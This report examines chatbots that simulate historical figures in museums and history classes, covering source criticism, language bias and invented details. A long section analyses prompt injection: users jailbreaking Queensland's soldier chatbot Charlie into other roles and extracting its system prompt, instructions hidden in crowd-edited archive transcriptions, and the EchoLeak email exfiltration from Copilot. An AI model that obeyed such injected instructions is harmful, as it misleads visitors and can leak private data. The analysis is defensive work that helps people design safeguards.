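Simulating a historical person is easiest to justify when the person left a large body of their own words and sought a public, and when most questions concern their work. Even then, the chatbot should make it easy to see which sentences the person actually wrote. Simulation is much harder to justify for victims of atrocities, because the questions people most want to ask are often ones the victims could not answer. It is also harder to justify for perpetrators, because an accurate imitation and a softened one are both unacceptable.

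### Real people, composites and objects

A museum can lower these risks by replacing the historical person with an openly fictional character, a composite character based on many real lives, or an object that speaks.

| Speaker | Example | What the chatbot has to invent | Who suffers from a bad answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real person with many records | Dalí | Views on anything he never discussed | The person's reputation and relatives |
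| Real person with few records | Eleanor of Castile | Nearly all personal thoughts and feelings | The person's reputation; people affected by their actions |
| Composite | The strikers at the Workers Museum | A life story and opinions | The group the character represents |
| Object | The Venus of Arles | A personality | The museum; communities with a claim to the object |

Portraying a real person carries risks even when that person died centuries ago. Leeds Castle has an avatar of Eleanor of Castile, a queen who died in 1290, which ArtsWave describes as answering visitors' questions. She has no close relatives alive to object, but few records reveal her private thoughts, so the avatar's makers have to invent most of what makes her seem human. Eleanor also acquired estates by taking over debts that landowners owed to Jewish moneylenders, and her husband expelled the Jews from England in the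 year she died. A charming avatar that talked about gardens and left out this history would have much the same fault as the simulated Ford.

Composites avoid attributing invented words to a named person, and they suit people who left few records, such as the ordinary soldiers represented by Queensland's Charlie. However, visitors may take one invented worker's opinions as those of workers in general. Composites don't prevent softening either. Five of the 15 personas in the study by Sturgeon and colleagues were types instead of individuals, and the model's internal representation of what is true stayed much the same across all 15. A composite factory owner who regrets employing children as soon as a visitor disapproves is no more accurate than a real owner portrayed the same way. Curators should base each important opinion on a document from someone in that position, and include people who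 disagreed.

Objects, like the Met's sculptures, are usually the safest characters for a chatbot to speak as, because it has less to invent. At an exhibition in Arles about a sculpture of Venus, an animated version of the sculpture answers visitors in the first person. Ask Mona (2026), which designed it, describes a grandmother fetching her two granddaughters so that they could try it together. This is the supplier's own account, but it suggests that a chatbot can bring a family into a conversation without speaking as a dead person.

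Workers found the Venus in Arles in 1651, broken and without arms. The sculptor François Girardon restored it for Louis XIV and added the apple and mirror it now holds. A chatbot speaking as the sculpture can explain all this from the records, but one speaking as the goddess might claim that she had always held the apple.

Speaking in the first person is riskier for contested objects and human remains. If soldiers looted a bronze and its original owners want it back, a chatbot that speaks as the bronze and says it is happy in the museum favours the museum's side of the dispute. A mummified person is a dead human being, even if the catalogue gives the body an object number. Salway describes Google's collection of talking artefacts as learning companions, a cheerful role that suits everyday objects better than looted bronzes or human remains. In these cases, a museum can keep the conversation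 but drop the first person, so that a guide explains who disagrees and why.

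## Use in history teaching

A correct answer from a chatbot is usually enough for a museum visitor, but a pupil who copies it into an exercise book may have skipped the lesson. History teachers also want pupils to work out how anyone knows the answer. They teach this through source criticism, which means asking who made a source, when and for what purpose, and how it compares with other evidence. Jiang, Wang and Lu (2026) point out in *AI-assisted history education in China* that a pupil can remember facts without being able to do this.

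A letter or newspaper usually has a date and an author, but a chatbot blends many people's accounts into one confident-sounding answer, so pupils can't see where those people disagreed.

### One answer about a murder

On 22 June 1936 Johann Nelböck killed the philosopher Moritz Schlick, his former teacher at the University of Vienna. Jahrmann, Brandstetter and Glasauer (2025), in *ROBOPSY PL[AI]*, asked xAI's Grok 3 to fact-check a ChatGPT-narrated role-playing game about the murder. Grok replied that the killer was "a deranged former student" whose motives were "personal and psychological, not directly political".

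There is good evidence for this. Nelböck was convinced that Schlick was having an affair with a woman he himself was attracted to. He talked of shooting Schlick as early as 1931, later sent him threatening letters, and spent time in a psychiatric clinic with a diagnosis of schizophrenia. But at his trial he gave a political motive, claiming that Schlick, who was not Jewish, had promoted a "treacherous Jewish philosophy". In 1968 the philosopher Eckehart Köhler used interviews with witnesses to argue that Schlick's political opponents had exploited Nelböck's instability and driven him to murder. A pupil would not learn from Grok's sentence that historians still debate his motive.

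| Source | Maker and date | Likely purpose | Reason for caution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis of schizophrenia | Doctors, 1931 | To treat a patient | Modern doctors might disagree |
| Statement at the trial | Nelböck, after the murder | To avoid a death sentence | The judge might favour a political motive |
| Paper on right-wing activity among Vienna's philosophers | Köhler, 1968 | To show that others manipulated Nelböck | Witnesses were recalling events from about 30 years earlier |
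| Sentence about the motive | Grok 3, 2025 | To check a game for accuracy | It cites no document |

Nelböck's trial statement shows why a source's purpose matters. He made it to a judge of Austria's authoritarian regime, and he escaped execution. After Germany annexed Austria, the same argument helped him win parole from the Nazis. The statement is therefore weak evidence of why he killed Schlick, though it is better evidence of what he thought the court wanted to hear.

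A teacher can hand out Grok's sentence with these documents as one more source. Pupils can underline each claim and look for evidence. They can quickly confirm the killer's name, but "deranged" depends on the diagnosis, and "not directly political" is an interpretation. They can then ask who made the sentence. xAI trained the model, the researchers wrote the question, and many unnamed people wrote the text the model learned from.

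The instructions given to a model also matter. ChatGPT's output had stressed right-wing ideology when it ran a game, while Grok and a model from the French company Mistral, both instructed to act as critics, produced objections to that emphasis. Jahrmann and colleagues think models acting as critics stick to facts and avoid interpretation. One game and two critics can't establish a general rule, but pupils can easily change the instructions and see whether the motive changes too. In *AI's Personas and Historical Knowledge*, Werner (2026) compared configurations more systematically, giving the same five textbook prompts to ChatGPT with default settings, ChatGPT in the role of an analytical researcher, and other configurations.

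EdSurge's *Should Students Chat With AI Versions of Historical Figures?* (2024) reports that some educators fear these chatbots will leave pupils less time for primary sources. *Lighthouse*, a chatbot for civil rights archives, could have the opposite effect, because it can lead students to documents that are hard to find with an archive's own search. *Lighthouse* (2026) predicts that university instructors will give students the documents behind the chatbot and have them compare its replies with both the documents and historians' work. The prediction seems reasonable, but it depends on instructors making time for students to read the documents.

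### Pupils who build the chatbot themselves

*AI Chatbots to Support Disciplinary Literacy in Social Studies* (Gomes, Junco and colleagues, 2026) describes a lesson that Gomes designed and taught in northern Illinois. In their Spanish-language social studies classes, 41 sixth- and seventh-grade pupils, mostly aged 11 to 13, made chatbots of historical figures. The sixth-graders worked on Hammurabi, the Babylonian king known for his laws, before their unit on ancient civilisations. The seventh-graders had just finished a unit on the founding of the United States and chose figures such as George Washington.

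Pupils researched the person's life, beliefs and legacy and filled in a planning sheet. They then wrote at least five questions and typed their plan into MagicSchool, a classroom AI platform that the teacher had set up. After the platform generated the chatbot, they asked it at least three of their questions, wrote down the replies and considered which sources might confirm or contradict them. Finally, they wrote about what they had learned.

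Pupils who create the chatbot character themselves know who made the source. One told the simulated Hammurabi, "You have a ruthless, brave, and determined personality." A pupil who has typed that is less likely to take a ruthless reply as evidence about Babylon. But the model also adds details from its training. One pupil asked the teacher whether Hammurabi had really done something that hadn't come up in class, and another wanted to know whether Washington spoke Spanish and how to tell that it was really him.

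These two questions are the best evidence of source criticism in the study, although other pupils sometimes treated the chatbot as an authority. Some of the more sophisticated questions are weaker evidence because the teacher had given pupils model questions to follow. For example, several pupils asked Hammurabi what was happening in Babylon that inspired his laws. Gomes and colleagues didn't set out to measure improvement and had no comparison class.

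The lesson would be stronger if pupils also compared the chatbot's replies with the stone pillar on which Hammurabi's laws survive. Its opening text praises the king as the gods' choice to bring justice to the land, so even a twelve-year-old can see why he would want people to read it.

### What pupils know afterwards

Few studies have measured what pupils learn from AI in history lessons. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in History Learning*, a review of work from 2020 to 2026, screened 312 records and analysed only 10 articles in depth. Another review, *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in History Education*, covers 18 empirical studies. Jiang and colleagues searched a database of 1,063 records on AI in education, current to April 2024, and found no study of history teaching. They found a later study of 36 history teachers in Guangzhou, but it examined how the teachers used AI,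 not what their pupils learned.

In *Comparison of Traditional Learning Methods Versus Chatbots in History Lessons in Austria*, Pinter, Tusha and colleagues (2025) split a secondary school class into two groups with the same assignments. One group could use only reference books, while the other could use ChatGPT. The groups' knowledge test results did not differ significantly on either open or multiple-choice questions. According to the teacher, the ChatGPT group worked faster and asked more follow-up questions.

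A single class is too small to show that the two methods work equally well. In a class of 24, for example, each group would have 12 pupils, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations. That is far more than most teaching methods achieve. The result is still useful to a teacher under pressure to replace books with a chatbot, because it shows no sign of a dramatic gain. The value of the time saved depends on how pupils use it.

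Learners can also feel closer to the past while learning less about it. *Mirroring the Past* (2026) had 36 people watch history videos with two kinds of AI-generated presenter. One had the learner's own face and voice and appeared as a version of them living in the past, while the other didn't resemble them. People felt more absorbed in the story and more connected to the presenter when it had their likeness, but their quiz scores were lower. In interviews, some found the likeness uncanny or so novel that it distracted them from the history. These were recorded videos, so the result may not hold for chatbots. Still, it is a good reason not to treat the emotional connection that staff at the Dalí Museum valued in their chatbot as a sign of learning.

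None of these tests shows whether pupils become better at judging a chatbot's replies. Jiang and colleagues suggest checking whether pupils can defend their conclusions without AI and whether they remember what they learned. A teacher could also give pupils the relevant documents and a reply with five planted errors, then count how many errors they find. The teacher should also count the true statements pupils reject, because a pupil who distrusts everything would find all five errors without having learned to judge evidence.

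### When the language changes the answer

Comparing sources is harder if a model gives different accounts in different languages. In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025) tested 13 models in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English on 14 statements about disputed matters. A medieval historian helped word the statements. The models first had to answer yes or no, then rate their agreement from 1 to 10, and finally write an essay of up to 500 words. Another model rated each essay's stance. The researchers ran the tests four times with the same settings and a fifth time at a lower temperature.

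In all four languages, the models nearly always gave the same answer on whether Ion Antonescu's wartime regime was responsible for the crimes of the Holocaust in Romania. Their answers differed more on subjects tied to national pride. Cocu and colleagues scored how closely the answers in each language matched the consensus across all models and languages, with 1 as complete agreement. Answers in Hungarian scored 0.38 on whether Transylvania was predominantly Romanian in 1918. Answers in Russian scored 0.31 on whether the population, language and culture of Dacia, roughly modern Romania, continued after the Romans left, and 0.15 on whether communist leader Nicolae Ceaușescu's early contributions to people's welfare were "irrefutable".

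Cocu and colleagues attribute the differences to national narratives in the models' training text. This is plausible, but they didn't examine that text, and translation could explain some of the differences. A slightly weaker equivalent of "irrefutable" in another language might turn a no into a yes. The models also weren't allowed to answer "It depends", which is what many historians would say about Ceaușescu.

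The models also contradicted themselves within one language. In English and Hungarian, only 75% of yes-or-no answers stayed the same across four identical runs, compared with 78% in Romanian and 81% in Russian. With 13 models and 14 statements, this means the answer changed at least once for about 45 of the 182 model-statement pairs in English. Many models also gave a rating that contradicted their yes-or-no answer. A teacher who asks a question once in Romanian and once in Hungarian therefore can't tell a national difference from chance, and should ask several times in each language. Even consistent answers may be wrong. The Russian answers were the most stable overall but departed furthest from the consensus on Ceaușescu.

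The models date from 2025 or earlier and some are small, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. But the test is easy to repeat, and it would suit a Transylvanian school where some pupils speak Romanian at home and others Hungarian. They could compare the replies about 1918 with Hungary's 1910 census, which recorded Romanian as the mother tongue of slightly more than half the region's people. They could then ask who conducted the census, why it recorded language instead of nationality, and which borders of Transylvania the figure is based on. Museums that offer a chatbot in several languages also need to test its answers in each one.

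### A game about the Schlick murder

The game that Grok criticised was part of an exhibition in Vienna in 2025. Jahrmann and colleagues wanted to see how models present collective memory, meaning the past as a group remembers it, whether or not historians agree. The player is a time traveller from 2036 who arrives outside the university a week before the murder and has to find out why it happened. Visitors chose one of five models to narrate the game. The model described each scene and offered four actions, and the visitor chose one by pressing a button. The game was meant to last ten turns.

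The researchers told the models to keep to the historical facts but supplied very few, because they wanted to see what the models would produce by themselves. They first tried typed input, but the models let players succeed at almost anything, and one researcher overthrew the Austrian government single-handedly in the game, so the researchers chose buttons instead.

Over two months, the installation recorded 206 sessions, of which 24 failed for technical reasons. In three more, Meta's Llama 3.1 refused to play a game involving murder. The narrators usually identified Nelböck correctly, but they also invented people and described dead people as if they were alive. Llama's introductions mentioned the former chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss, whom Nazis had assassinated in 1934, and reported that the German president Hindenburg, who died the same year, was in better health.

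The researchers also compared 115 introductions from nine models. Schlick's name appeared in 71 of them, with Claude Sonnet 4 naming him every time and Gemini 2.5 Flash never doing so. These counts are weak evidence of what the models knew, because the prompt told them to introduce the murder only after about ten turns. The invented details are a more serious problem for teaching, because many visitors had never heard of the murder and were unlikely to notice any errors by the narrator.

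One young woman was shocked to find herself the leader of a Nazi group in the game, unable to get out of the role. She compared the experience to having "false memories", then played again with another model and saw how much the story changed. This is only one person's reaction, and nobody tested what visitors later believed. She could talk to the researchers afterwards, but a pupil playing at home would have had nobody to explain what had happened.

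### Guidance for teachers

In its 2025 principles for AI in history education, the American Historical Association favours teaching students how to use and question AI over banning it, and asks teachers to set clear rules about which uses they allow. Ruchniewicz (2026), in *AI in History Education*, examines these principles, their authors' views and other historians' responses. Lavis and Burn (2026), in *Why history is the future*, published by Britain's Historical Association, argue that history lessons themselves help pupils become competent users of AI. The argument is attractive because many pupils consider history irrelevant to their future, but it depends on pupils questioning a chatbot as they would a treaty or a newspaper. The pupils in Illinois did so only some of the time.

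UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, puts more emphasis on protecting pupils. Its 2023 guidance on generative AI suggested a minimum age of 13 for using such tools in class, which would exclude most of the sixth-graders who questioned Hammurabi. Its 2024 report on AI and the Holocaust warned that models can invent events and testimony, and gave the example of ChatGPT describing a "Holocaust by drowning", which never took place.

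Since before ChatGPT existed, the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance, an intergovernmental organisation, and the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum have warned teachers against activities in which pupils act as victims or perpetrators. The museum is concerned that pupils may come away believing they know what the Holocaust was like. This advice applies directly to a game in which the player can become a Nazi leader. It applies less directly to the Anne Frank chatbots, because the program plays the victim, but pupils could still get the same false impression.

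Jahrmann and colleagues note that historical topics have recently become more common in role-playing games, some of which teach players about exploitation, discrimination or political oppression. But for the Holocaust, a teacher can follow the advice of both the historians and the Holocaust educators by having pupils check a chatbot's factual answer against testimony and documents, without role-play.

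### The teacher as reviewer

Teachers can correct a chatbot's errors sooner than most museum staff. The pupil who doubted Hammurabi's reply could ask a teacher within seconds. A teacher also knows which pupils tend to believe everything on a screen, and can stop the activity if one becomes upset. If pupils talk a character out of its role, as users did with Queensland's Charlie, the teacher may see it happen.

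A teacher cannot watch 30 screens at once. SchoolAI's *Historic Figure Chatbot* lets teachers read every conversation, but this helps only if they have time. The 41 pupils in Illinois each had to ask at least three questions, so they received at least 123 replies. Te Papa's staff needed about two minutes to check each AI-written catalogue description. At that rate, checking the chatbot's replies would take more than four hours, and pupils would already have read them. A teacher can save most of that time by putting one conversation on the classroom screen for everyone to discuss.

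A curator may spend a career on one period, but a school history teacher can go from Babylon to the Cold War in a single day, so schools are less likely to have an expert on each topic. Teachers will catch a chatbot's wrong date in a topic they know well, but they may miss an outdated interpretation or an invented minor figure in one they don't. They can reduce this risk by using chatbots only for topics where they have a good set of documents, and by reading those documents before the lesson.

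Some teachers also write the chatbot's instructions. *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026) studied science teachers who used a tool to set a chatbot's role and limits, and recommends giving teachers ways to check whether the chatbot behaves as they intended. History teachers need such checks at least as much. A science teacher can often compare a reply with a known result, but a history teacher reading a reply about Nelböck's motive has to judge whether it treats the evidence fairly.

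Pupils can check some of the chatbot's claims. If each of 30 pupils looks for one claim in the textbook or the documents, the class can check 30 claims in one lesson. The teacher can then check the claims that pupils couldn't settle and recheck a few that they thought they had settled.

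## Attempts to override the chatbot's instructions

Pupils use the same text box to ask a simulated soldier about trench foot and to tell it to play a different character. In both cases, the model receives the pupil's message, the system prompt and any retrieved passages as a single sequence of tokens.

David C., a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote in the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025) that current LLMs "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data".

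Databases once had a similar weakness. Suppose an archive's website has a box for a soldier's surname, and the software pastes whatever anyone types there into a command written in SQL, the usual language for querying databases. Someone who types part of a command instead of a surname may be able to make the database list every record or delete them all. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the typed text separately, so the database treats the typed text only as a surname to look up.

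An LLM has no separate channel for instructions. Chat models receive markers showing which text came from the operator and which from the user, and companies train the models to give the operator's text more weight. But the markers are tokens like the rest of the text, and the training makes a model more likely to obey the operator without guaranteeing that it will. According to Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025), the NCSC warns that organisations may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely and advises them to work on limiting the damage.

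### Direct injection, indirect injection and stray questions

Telling a chatbot that it is now a television character is direct prompt injection, because the user is trying to replace its instructions, even if the conversation that follows is harmless. Asking a simulated soldier for his favourite colour is only off topic, because the question leaves the instructions in place, though they may not cover it.

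Off-topic questions and prompt injections need different defences. The scope restrictions described earlier catch many off-topic questions, but an injection can stay on topic throughout. A user who gets a simulated soldier to mock the dead of Gallipoli is still talking about the First World War, so a filter that checks only the subject would not block the conversation.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material the model reads. Archives hold plenty of material that outsiders wrote or can alter, including archived websites, donated files and visitors' comments. Unlike in a direct injection, where the person who sees the reply also wrote the instructions, a visitor who gets a manipulated answer from an archive has no reason to suspect anything.

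The transcription of a historical document can contain instructions for an LLM that were not in the original. Trove, the National Library of Australia's newspaper database, lets the public correct text that software has extracted from scans. Somebody could therefore type an instruction into the text of a wartime article, and a chatbot that later indexed the article would index the instruction too. There is no report of anyone doing this to a museum or archive chatbot, and an institution that indexes a fixed copy of the text would be exposed only to changes made before it was copied.

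### Charlie, the virtual veteran

In April 2024 the State Library of Queensland released Charlie, a chatbot that plays an Australian soldier of the First World War. According to the library's *Charlie the AI soldier enlists with State Library* (2024), the chatbot is meant to help Queenslanders, especially schoolchildren, learn about the war from the library's digitised records. The library put Charlie on the website of Anzac Square Memorial Galleries, part of Queensland's state war memorial in Brisbane.

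TalkVia AI, a Queensland company, developed the chatbot Charlie with the State Library of Queensland. According to the library's FAQ page, *Virtual Veterans*, they wrote a background and persona for a fictional veteran and set guidelines for the subjects the chatbot could discuss. An image model generated Charlie's face using the library's portraits of soldiers. They used a standard Microsoft voice because the alternatives with Australian accents still sounded slightly American.

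The State Library of Queensland's *Virtual Veterans Student User Guide* lists the sources that the developers indexed: more than 1.5 million words of transcribed archival documents, including letters and diaries by men and women who served, over 50,000 Queensland newspaper articles from 1914 to 1918, and 12 volumes of the official history of Australia in the war. Charlie's answers linked to these sources, and users could download a transcript of the conversation.

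Before the launch, teachers and representatives of the Returned and Services League (RSL), the main Australian veterans' organisation, tried the chatbot and supported it. Raunik, in *Engaging with Heritage Collections*, quotes a teacher who said that "all my natural questions are being answered well". Natural questions are a good way to find dull or mistaken answers, but testers learn very little from them about how the chatbot responds to a user who wants it to fail.

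The library had announced Charlie for Anzac Day, 25 April, when Australians and New Zealanders remember their war dead, but it posted a link on X on 23 April. *Encountering Virtual Veterans* (Jester, 2024) notes that the post had more than 690,000 views one day later. By then, users were replying with screenshots in which the chatbot no longer kept to its role as a wartime soldier.

The Canberra Times reported that users had turned Charlie into a 50-year-old fashionista, a personal assistant and the sitcom psychiatrist Frasier Crane. The chatbot also played Doctor Who and recalled battles with the Daleks. Gizmodo Australia (2024) got it to play a television salesperson and explain a type of screen, but thought the explanation was poor. The technology critic David Gerard needed about five messages to get it to explain a data format that programmers use. Hackaday's *Australian Library Uses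 Chatbot To Imitate Veteran With Predictable Results* also describes it giving lessons in the programming language Python and legal advice in the style of the heroine of *Legally Blonde*.

None of this required technical skill. The users typed ordinary sentences, and in most of the reported cases they assigned the chatbot a new role. Such requests were probably easy for the model to follow, because the library's instructions had already asked it to pretend to be someone.

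Users also got Charlie to disclose its system prompt. Hackaday reproduced a copy with one line highlighted, which the developer had apparently added to discourage the jokes. If that is right, somebody must have extracted the prompt again even after the change. The disclosure did little harm, and even Hackaday, which disliked the project, concluded from the instructions that its purpose was educational. It would have been more serious if the prompt had contained a password or a private remark about a donor. Institutions should write every system prompt assuming that visitors will read it.

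Charlie told Natalie Jester, a researcher at the University of Gloucestershire, its age and what soldiers ate, but when she asked for its favourite colour, it replied that it could only answer questions about the war. The restriction blocked this harmless question but failed to stop Doctor Who. Jester's article doesn't say when the conversation took place, so she may have spoken to Charlie after the developer tightened the instructions, in which case the refusal may have been a side effect of that change.

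### What the library changed

The Library Board of Queensland, which governs the library, wrote in its 2023–24 annual report that social media users reported the jailbreaks on 24 April and that the developer resolved the issue within two hours of notification. The Canberra Times cites an X user who said the fix came at midday on 25 April. Both accounts could be right if the developer made more than one change. The library told the newspaper that it had made updates since the launch and would keep monitoring the chatbot.

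The library also said that there had been no security breaches of the Anzac Square website "that links to the chatbot". This may well be true, and it is reassuring about the memorial's web pages and any data behind them, but it doesn't cover the chatbot's instructions, which users had already copied and published. Nobody had to break into the website to do this, because the chatbot was designed to accept messages from the public and reply to them.

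A jailbreak normally affects only the conversation in which it happens, because the software sends the original system prompt again when someone else starts a new one. A pupil who opened Charlie that afternoon would still have talked to the usual soldier. Jester compares the risks with those of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that repeated racist material it had learned from users in 2016. Tay posted its replies publicly on Twitter, while most people who saw Charlie as Frasier Crane saw him in a screenshot. Screenshots can leave out the messages that produced the reply. The library's downloadable transcripts include those messages, but pranksters have no reason to post the transcripts.

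Later changes went beyond the instructions. SecurityBrief Australia's *Virtual Veterans AI project wins VALA Award for Queensland library* (2025) describes an audit with tools from ORCA Opti, a company that has since bought TalkVia. One tool ran more than 10,000 simulated attacks on the chatbot. Another screens conversations as they happen for over 30 known types of attack, and a third looks for suspicious activity. According to the article, no further jailbreaks have been recorded since the tools were installed.

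This is the seller's account of its own product. The article doesn't report how many of the 10,000 attacks succeeded, before or after the repairs, or how anyone looked for later jailbreaks. The pranksters may also have lost interest. The Library Board of Queensland counted only 5,303 uses of Charlie in the year to June 2025, and a rarely used chatbot will have few jailbreaks whatever its defences.

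None of these tools addresses wrong answers to honest questions. Hackaday says Charlie regularly got facts about the war wrong and contradicted itself, but gives no examples. Gizmodo Australia called the project distasteful but found the chatbot's answers to simple questions about food, weapons and disease fairly articulate.

### How many people used Charlie

The library has published several usage figures, and they don't agree.

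| Period | Sessions or uses | Questions | Account from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 April to 21 September 2024 | 26,138 | 196,657 | Raunik |
| 25 April 2024 to 18 September 2025 | 23,174 | 173,953 | State Library of Queensland |
| Year to June 2024 | 26,000 | – | Library Board of Queensland |
| Year to June 2025 | 5,303 | – | Library Board of Queensland |

The second row comes from the State Library of Queensland's *Virtual Veterans* (2025), a presentation for an award. It covers almost a year more than the first row but reports 22,704 fewer questions. Its count starts three days later, so it leaves out the first rush of visitors and the busiest day of the jailbreaks. Those three days could explain the whole difference only if people asked 22,704 questions in them, plus as many as visitors asked in the whole year after September 2024. The library may also have removed automated traffic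 or changed how it counts, but it does not explain the difference.

Both sets of figures give about 7.5 questions per session, so this average is more reliable than either total. The figures don't show how many questions were attempts to override the instructions, so nobody outside the library can work out how often such attempts succeeded.

### How well the defences hold up

Rewriting the system prompt is the quickest defence, as the two-hour repair shows. It costs almost nothing and stops people copying a trick they saw on social media. But the model may still follow the attack instead of the new instruction, and the personas at the Workers Museum strayed from their instructions even when nobody was trying to make them.

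Filters are a second defence. An input filter screens the user's message, much as the relevance check on the Carl-Nielsen chatbot did, and an output filter checks the reply before the user sees it. A commenter under Hackaday's article proposed using a second AI to screen out the pranks, and the developer later installed roughly that. Input filters have to recognise tricks, which users can phrase in countless ways. A filter that reads only the latest message will also miss a user who changes the subject gradually, as Gerard did over five messages. If the filter is itself an LLM, users can try to trick it too.

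Output filtering is easier in a specialised chatbot, because the filter can catch off-topic replies regardless of what the user typed. If somebody turns Charlie into Doctor Who, for example, the filter can block a reply about Daleks because it doesn't belong in a conversation about 1915. Replies that stay on the subject, such as an insult to the dead in a soldier's vocabulary, would still be hard to catch. Filtering also delays the answer, since the filter has to check at least part of each reply before the visitor sees it.

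Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports one of the better tests of filters. The company trained input and output filters to block help with dangerous weapons and tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks. The filters cut the share that worked from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of harmless requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points, but the filters increased the computing power needed by nearly a quarter. Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system, and within a week four participants had passed all eight levels of the challenge. A museum's filter has to recognise a much vaguer category than weapons, and few museums could afford as much testing.

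The third defence is to train the model to rank instructions by their source, with the operator's above the user's and both above anything in a retrieved document. *The Instruction Hierarchy*, by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, described this method in April 2024, the same month Charlie launched. The trained model was considerably harder to override, even by attacks it had not seen in training, but it also refused some harmless requests. Major companies now train their models in similar ways, so a chatbot built on a recent model should resist the simple role changes of 2024 better than Charlie did. However, training only makes a model tend to follow the ranking and does not enforce a separation between instructions and data, as databases can.

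Tests with fixed lists of attacks make defences look stronger than they are. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) examined 12 published defences, including special prompts, filters and further training. Most were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got through most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Charlie's 10,000 simulated attacks are therefore weak evidence of how well it would resist real attacks, because a person who fails once can look at the reply and try something else.

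Even a defence that rarely fails will fail somewhere if enough people try. Suppose one stops 99% of attempts, and that the attempts are independent of each other. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63%. If one in a thousand of the people who viewed the library's post had made a single attempt, there would have been about 690 attempts. The chance of at least one success would have been 99.9%, and the expected number of successes about seven. Real attempts are not independent, because people copy what worked for others. For a museum that wants to avoid ridicule, the percentage of blocked attacks is less informative than it sounds, because one funny screenshot is enough to cause it.

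### What the chatbot can reach

Some attempts will succeed, and the damage they do depends on what the chatbot can read and do. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reports the NCSC's advice to treat an LLM as a "confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that has been tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. An earlier NCSC post lists three possible results of prompt injection: offensive content, the disclosure of confidential information, and unintended effects in other systems that accept the model's output.

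| What the chatbot can reach | Example | Likely damage | Most useful limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public records | Charlie | Embarrassing replies; free use of a model the institution pays for | A check on replies and a cap on messages |
| Personal data | A guide that remembers visitors | One visitor obtains another's information | Access only to the current visitor's data |
| Files from outsiders | An archive chatbot that reads donated files | Hidden instructions change other people's answers | A staff check before files enter the knowledge base |
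| Actions | A chatbot that orders boxes or sends email | False orders; messages in the institution's name | Fixed limits in ordinary software; staff approval |

Charlie was relatively low-risk. The library's AI principles allow staff to give AI tools only collection data that is already public, so no jailbreak could extract a confidential letter from the knowledge base. Each reply in the Python lessons cost money, but a limit on the number of messages per visitor would keep the cost small.

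Conversation records are more sensitive than the collection. The library says that Charlie doesn't store personal data from conversations, but also that the library reviews questions and answers to improve the chatbot. To review a question, the library must keep it for at least a while, along with anything personal in it. Software can remove names but will miss some. The simplest protection against prompt injection is to keep the records somewhere the chatbot can't search. A jailbroken Charlie could then reveal only what its current user had just typed.

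Accepting files adds risk even when the chatbot can only answer questions. If a visitor uploads a photograph of a letter and the chatbot uses it only in that conversation, any instructions hidden in it affect only that visitor. Once the file enters the shared knowledge base, those instructions can affect everyone who uses the chatbot. At the London Transport Museum, staff rather than visitors supply the talking poster's documents. MuseumNext recommends such control over an institution's data as a way to make these projects achievable, and it also gives outsiders fewer places to hide instructions.

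Overriding an office assistant's instructions can do much more harm, because the assistant may have access to a user's email and files. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in one such assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker only had to send an email with hidden instructions. When the recipient later asked Copilot about something related, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send private information to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers. A museum registrar who uses such an assistant to look up a loan receives email from strangers every day, so the museum's internal tools may deserve more attention than the chatbot on its website.

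The programmer Simon Willison calls the three conditions that let such attacks steal data the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted people, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. If a reading-room assistant knows readers' names and past orders, for example, the archive could give it only documents that staff have checked and block it from opening links or sending messages.

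Ordinary software should enforce the limits on a chatbot that can take actions. For example, if an archive's chatbot can order boxes from the store, a user can try to override a system prompt that tells it to order no more than five per reader. If the ordering system itself rejects the sixth box, the limit holds whatever a user persuades the model to request. Similarly, a chatbot that suggests corrections to the catalogue should be able to add them to a queue for a cataloguer but not to change records.

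### Ridicule at a war memorial

The attack on Charlie was minor by these measures. Nobody is known to have lost data or money, and the published screenshots were mostly silly. But a chatbot that plays a soldier on a memorial's website can embarrass people who had no part in building it.

One reason is the portrait of Charlie, a fictional character whose face is based on photographs of men who served, some of whom have living descendants. Gizmodo Australia objected to this use of servicemen's faces and complained that the chatbot drew attention away from honest accounts of the war. Its article appeared the day before Anzac Day, as many families were preparing to attend a dawn service.

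Jester argues that Charlie, the memorial's soldier chatbot, presents a state-approved version of history as though it were first-hand testimony, which makes it harder to dispute. Even the moving dots shown while Charlie prepares a reply suggest a person typing. A jailbreak gives that authority to whatever a user makes the chatbot say. The users who did this in April 2024 wanted a joke about AI, but somebody could have used the same method to make Charlie insult Turkish or Aboriginal servicemen.

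Better security would have satisfied only some of the critics. Raunik lists three kinds of unfavourable response: objections to the use of AI, objections to the content, and jailbreaks. People who objected to a machine speaking as a soldier would still have objected if it had never left its role. But the jailbreaks gave them a vivid example, and probably brought the project to the attention of many people who would otherwise never have heard of it.

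The lasting harm is hard to measure and may have been small. The library kept Charlie online, and the project won a Queensland AI award in 2024 and an award from VALA, an Australian library technology organisation, in 2025. Private donors still support it. The State Library of Queensland's *Meet Charlie* offers workshops built around the chatbot to pupils in Years 7 to 10.

The library could have found the same faults with much less harm by giving Charlie to a few classes of 14-year-olds a month before launch and offering a prize to anyone who made it drop its soldier persona. Instead, it opened Charlie to the public online two days before Anzac Day, Australia's national day of remembrance, when pranksters had the largest audience and staff had the least time to respond.

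## Review by curators and other experts

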